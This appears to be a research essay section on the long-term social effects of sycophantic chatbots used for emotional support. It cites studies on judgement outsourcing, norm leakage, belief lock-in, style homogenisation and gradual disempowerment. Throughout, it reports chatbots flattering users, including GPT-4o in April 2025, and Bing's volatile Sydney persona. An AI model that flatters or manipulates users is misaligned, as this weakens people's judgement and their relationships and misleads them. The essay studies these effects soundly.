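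Courts are poorly suited to harm that shows up only in statistics. A civil court generally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the claimant's injury. If a model raised the share of users in severe distress from 5% to 5.5%, it would have caused one in eleven of those cases. The chance that it caused any particular claimant's distress would be only about 9%, so every claimant could lose even though the company had harmed many people. Sridharan (2025) points out in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* that courts accept some kinds of statistical evidence as proof of causation but reject others.

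Claimants with a detailed personal history have better prospects. In 2026, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms that addicted the plaintiff, according to the law journal Jotwell. In the remaining cases, a regulator could fine a company according to the estimated number of extra people harmed, without identifying them. The regulator would need a reliable estimate, but the company holds most of the data.

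## Whether shared influence could change society for the long term

In the previous section, the warmer model's comfort and harm each lasted a year. If some effects outlast the model that caused them, a one-year sum leaves out a lot, including effects on people now too young to use a chatbot.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, argue that some effects will last. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, and an earlier section cited another version of their essay for its point about scale. By character they mean an AI system's stable dispositions when it faces ethical choices, ambiguity or conflicting considerations, whether these come from the weights, the system prompt or other software. Sycophancy is part of a model's character in this sense. Their argument has four premises:

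- AI companies have wide latitude over the character of their models.
- A model's character affects how people decide and how they reflect on their values.
- Modest effects in single conversations add up over hundreds of millions of them.
- Some of these effects persist.

Much of the essay is about coups, wars and military AI, but its example of someone asking an AI how to vote is closer to emotional support. That person may have only weak views about the answer and how to think it through, so many different replies would satisfy them. The woman who asks whether to forgive her friend is in much the same position. In an 80000_Hours interview (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill predicted that people would hand over more and more decisions as they came to trust AI advisers.

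Shared influence can change society for the long term only if its effects persist, and this part of the argument has the least evidence. MacAskill and Davidson suggest several ways that today's choices could last. People may come to expect whatever behaviour they met first, company staff may resist changing what they have always done, and each generation of AI will help build the next. Users' ethical views may also change through contact with AI and with other people whose views AI has changed.

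### Would competition wash it out?

MacAskill and Davidson take especially seriously the counterargument that a company's own decisions about its model's character would make little difference. Companies have to please users and the public, so competition may leave them little choice of character. It may push them all towards sycophancy, or lead them to let every user choose a character. Users can also ignore a model's objections or instruct it to behave differently.

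They give four replies. First, the constraints are loose, since ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already differ and all have users. Second, some improvements cost a company almost nothing, because a user who is mildly annoyed by a suggestion to reflect on their values will probably not switch chatbots. Third, the constraints depend on history. If the first widely used models have ethical commitments, people may be horrified by a later one that helps with something wrong, whereas people used to obedient tools may expect obedience. The fourth reply, which has little to do with comfort or advice, is that governments will make demands once AI is powerful enough to threaten them, and companies could negotiate these in advance.

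The counterargument is only partly reassuring about emotional support. If competition makes every company's model sycophantic, no single company's choice matters much, but the models' influence on users becomes more correlated. If users choose their own characters instead, many may still pick a sycophantic one, as just over half did in the earlier experiment.

The reply about improvements that require little sacrifice is more promising. For example, a model could ask the woman how her friend might describe the evening. A company could test whether that question drives users away and whether it leads to more reconciliations.

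### Can companies train the character they want?

Online critics of the essay objected that it assumes companies can give a model the character they intend. One argued that the documents in which companies describe a model's character explain much less of its behaviour than the tasks they train it on, and that commercial pressure largely determines those tasks. Another thought the essay defined character so broadly that its claim that character matters was almost trivially true. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge in a footnote that some characters may be hard to train, because the text a model first learns from may steer it towards a few types.

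These doubts weaken the claim that companies have wide latitude, but they don't reduce the influence. OpenAI never intended GPT-4o to flatter people as it did in April 2025, but an accidental tendency reaches as many users as a deliberate one. If the tendency is hard to train away, it may recur in the next model.

### Habits learned young

Someone who learns at 13 to take every upset to a chatbot may still do so at 40. Nobody can know yet, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and its first 13-year-old users are now about 17.

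Studies describe how teenagers use chatbots now. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teenagers' accounts of companion apps, found that the apps let them confide at any hour and rehearse relationships. It also found that some became attached to the app, depended on it emotionally or used it in place of people.

Using an AI companion could be a useful habit if it lets people rehearse for interactions with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. It also cites a six-week trial in which people with a companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than people without one. The paper notes that the strongest studies suggesting that companions replace human contact had no comparison group without AI.

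### Handing personal judgements to AI

Adults' chat logs provide better evidence of a growing habit. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how often people ask a model to settle a personal question instead of helping them think about it. For example, a user might ask "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" instead of asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair. The researchers likewise distinguished asking what to do from asking for options, and having the model write a personal message from having it edit a draft.

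The researchers used a language model to classify 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. For any one person, the odds of asking for a judgement in a personal question rose by 40% a year, so someone who started at 50% would reach 58% after one year. The number of such requests per person more than doubled each year.

However, people's total use of chatbots also doubled each year, and requests for judgements did not grow significantly as a share of all messages. One reason is that people less often asked the model to write personal messages for them. The share did not change either in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People seem to be handing over more judgements largely because they are using chatbots more for everything. The 52 donors were unusual, though. The researchers recruited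 only people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, and most of those who qualified did not finish the study.

Many donors had not noticed the habit. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third among their uses of chatbots, but it came first in their logs. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common kind of request. After seeing the results, 19 said they wanted to ask for such judgements less often. One said they let AI decide when they were under stress and went back to working things out for themselves when life calmed down. If that is typical, the habit may come and go with stress. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone changed their behaviour, followed the model's judgements or became worse at making their own.

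The model's manner made only a small difference to how often people asked it for judgements. In the logs of the three-week sycophancy trial, these requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic version, 5.5% to the challenging version and 4.4% to the neutral one. The gap between the sycophantic and neutral versions did not widen during the trial.

### Losing practice with people

Asking a person for help takes some skill, because one has to choose whom to ask, admit the problem and put up with an awkward answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that people might ask others for help less. After one conversation, people who had used a sycophantic model were more likely than those who had used a neutral one to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). In the three-week trial, people still preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but the preference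 was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one.

They spent as much time with other people as before, so the trial did not show that anyone had lost practice. Nobody knows whether the effects would grow or level off after three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people could lose practice in giving support. If the woman no longer talks to her sister about her quarrels, the sister gets less practice at listening, even if she has never used a chatbot.

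### Norms of comfort and apology

Users don't need to thank a chatbot, apologise to it or worry about offending it. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues suggest that people may carry habits from these conversations into their dealings with one another, an effect the researchers call "norm leakage".

In the clearest of the cited experiments, a total of 1,261 participants worked with the same GPT-4 model, but the researchers told some of them that it was a person called Alex. Those who thought they were working with an AI used more demanding language and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. In other experiments, people cooperated less with one another after playing economic games against uncooperative bots.

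Most of this evidence covers only the short term, and Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how long the effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They add that some people may practise patience with a chatbot instead.

None of these experiments measured comfort or apology. Still, a norm could outlast whatever changed it, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect from others. In the experiments described earlier, people the model had flattered were less willing to apologise than those it had criticised. If enough people stopped apologising, others might stop expecting apologies and see less reason to apologise first, and retraining the model would not restore that expectation. But a small change might also fade if many people went on apologising as before.

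### Models that learn from people they have influenced

Companies train new models partly on what people write, and some of those people have been talking to older models. Text about a model can enter the training data too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney, and users and journalists published the conversations. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues report in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that Llama 3.1, an unrelated model, later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting.

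Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show mathematically how such a loop could fix a false belief in place. In their model, each user estimates some quantity from her own imperfect evidence and from what the AI tells her. The AI's estimate is itself built from its users' estimates, but she treats it as independent, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then learns her overconfident view and passes it on to everyone. If there are N − 1 users and one AI, the group never settles on the truth when

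(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

With hundreds of millions of users, the condition looks almost impossible to avoid unless the AI gives each user less weight as their number grows, which it probably would. If it averaged their views, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so false beliefs would become fixed only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

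Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what WildChat users wrote. The trend turned downwards at each of the three points where the site switched to a new version of GPT. Yet among GPT-3.5 users, variety rose over the whole period, and an analysis that followed heavy users individually found a significant fall on only two of six measures. New versions also differ from old ones in many ways besides being trained on newer human text, so the timing cannot show that the loop caused the change. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

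### A model of how writing styles converge

A mathematical model from July 2026 compares what happens to people's writing under three kinds of AI assistant. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe a style by how often features such as particular words or sentence patterns occur. Over many rounds, each writer moves towards

(1 − λ) × the writer's preferred style + λ × the assistant's style,

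where λ is now the pressure to conform.

Suppose two friends would naturally write "I hear you" in 10% and 30% of their comforting messages. The assistant initially uses the phrase in 40% of its own, and λ is 0.5. The table shows where their habits settle.

| Assistant | First friend | Second friend | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 points |
| Shared and fixed | 25% | 35% | 30% | 10 points |
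| Shared and retrained on both friends' writing | 15% | 25% | 20% | 10 points |
| Personalised, with two-thirds of the retraining weight on each friend's own writing | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20% | 15 points |

The fixed assistant moves both friends towards the rate its company happened to give it and halves the gap between them, so it produces both correlated influence and homogenisation. When the company retrains the assistant on what the friends write, the assistant's rate drifts to their average of 20%. The friends' average then stays where it started, but homogenisation remains because the gap is still halved. Personalisation preserves more of the gap, and an assistant retrained only on each friend's own writing would preserve all of it.

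The results are less clear-cut when people differ in how readily they conform. In simulations with 100 writers and ten features, the retrained shared assistant left less variety than the fixed one. With personalised assistants, the average difference between writers was about three times as large when each assistant learned only from its own user (0.171) as when all learned from the whole population (0.057). Thejaswi and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that people may conform more than is good for the group, because each person gains by sounding polished but ignores what others lose when everyone sounds alike.

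The model shows only what could happen with emotional coping, since it measures wording, not advice or decisions. The researchers chose its numbers to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from real writing. They also left out books, colleagues and friends, which influence how people write. The model treats each writer's preferred style as fixed and counts departures from it as a loss of welfare. But preserving someone's natural way of coping may not be good for them. If someone tends to avoid the other person after a quarrel, a personalised assistant could preserve that habit too.

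### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They think all three serve human needs partly because none can run without human work and thought. As AI replaces people in more roles, all three will depend on people less, and people will have less influence over them.

Customs and ideas compete to spread. Until now they have all needed people to carry them, so a custom that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community failed. AI weakens this limit because it can produce and spread ideas itself. It can also supply affection, patience and understanding that many people can't easily get from others, while society is still learning to recognise the risks.

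In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI takes over many of the roles of advisers, therapists and romantic partners. They do not think this is obviously bad in itself, but they expect people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful habits.

The argument might apply to coping. A man who never apologises will eventually run out of friends to comfort him, which gives him a reason to change. If a chatbot comforts him anyway, he has less reason to, and the habit can spread because people lose less by it. No trial described so far has shown this. The broader argument rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and cultural evolution, with little direct evidence about comfort or personal judgement.

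Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to their society, argue about it and organise against it, which can slow or reverse a trend. But Jedlička's list of neglected forces includes attachment and lock-in as well as resistance, so the criticism gives reason to be less certain about the future but doesn't show that the danger will pass. The #keep4o campaign shows that chatbot users can organise, but they organised to keep a model known for flattery.

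### The case for fading

Several things work against lasting change. Users get used to a chatbot's manner, although in the four-week trial their attachment did not fade even as the chatbot's appeal did. They can switch products, which helps if the products differ. Companies also replace models quickly. GPT-5.1, for example, lasted only four months in ChatGPT.

Replacing models averages out their errors only if successive models err in different directions. Suppose a company releases three models a year for ten years, and each typically shifts its users by 0.1 SD in one direction or the other. If the 30 shifts are independent, their average has a spread of only 0.018 SD. If each pair of shifts has a correlation of 0.5, the spread is 0.072 SD, and most of the protection from averaging is lost. The steady rise in relationship-seeking suggests that some tendencies carry over between generations.

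Effects on individuals fade too. In the hidden-persuasion experiment on social media, the shift in opinion roughly halved each month. But someone who keeps using a chatbot receives new influence before the old has worn off. If each month adds a shift of d, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift survives until the next month, the total approaches

d / (1 − f).

Suppose using the chatbot adds an effect of d = 0.01 SD in each period, and a fraction f of the accumulated effect carries over to the next. The total levels off at 0.02 SD if f = 0.5 and at 0.1 SD if f = 0.9. If f = 1, nothing fades and the total never stops growing. Fading therefore limits the effect but doesn't remove it while people keep using the chatbot.

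The value of f may be much higher for habits than for opinions about social media, because people repeat habits and others adjust to them. If the woman stops calling her sister when she is upset, the sister may stop expecting the call. Researchers could estimate how long such changes last by asking long-term users to give up chatbots for several months and recording whom they turn to instead.
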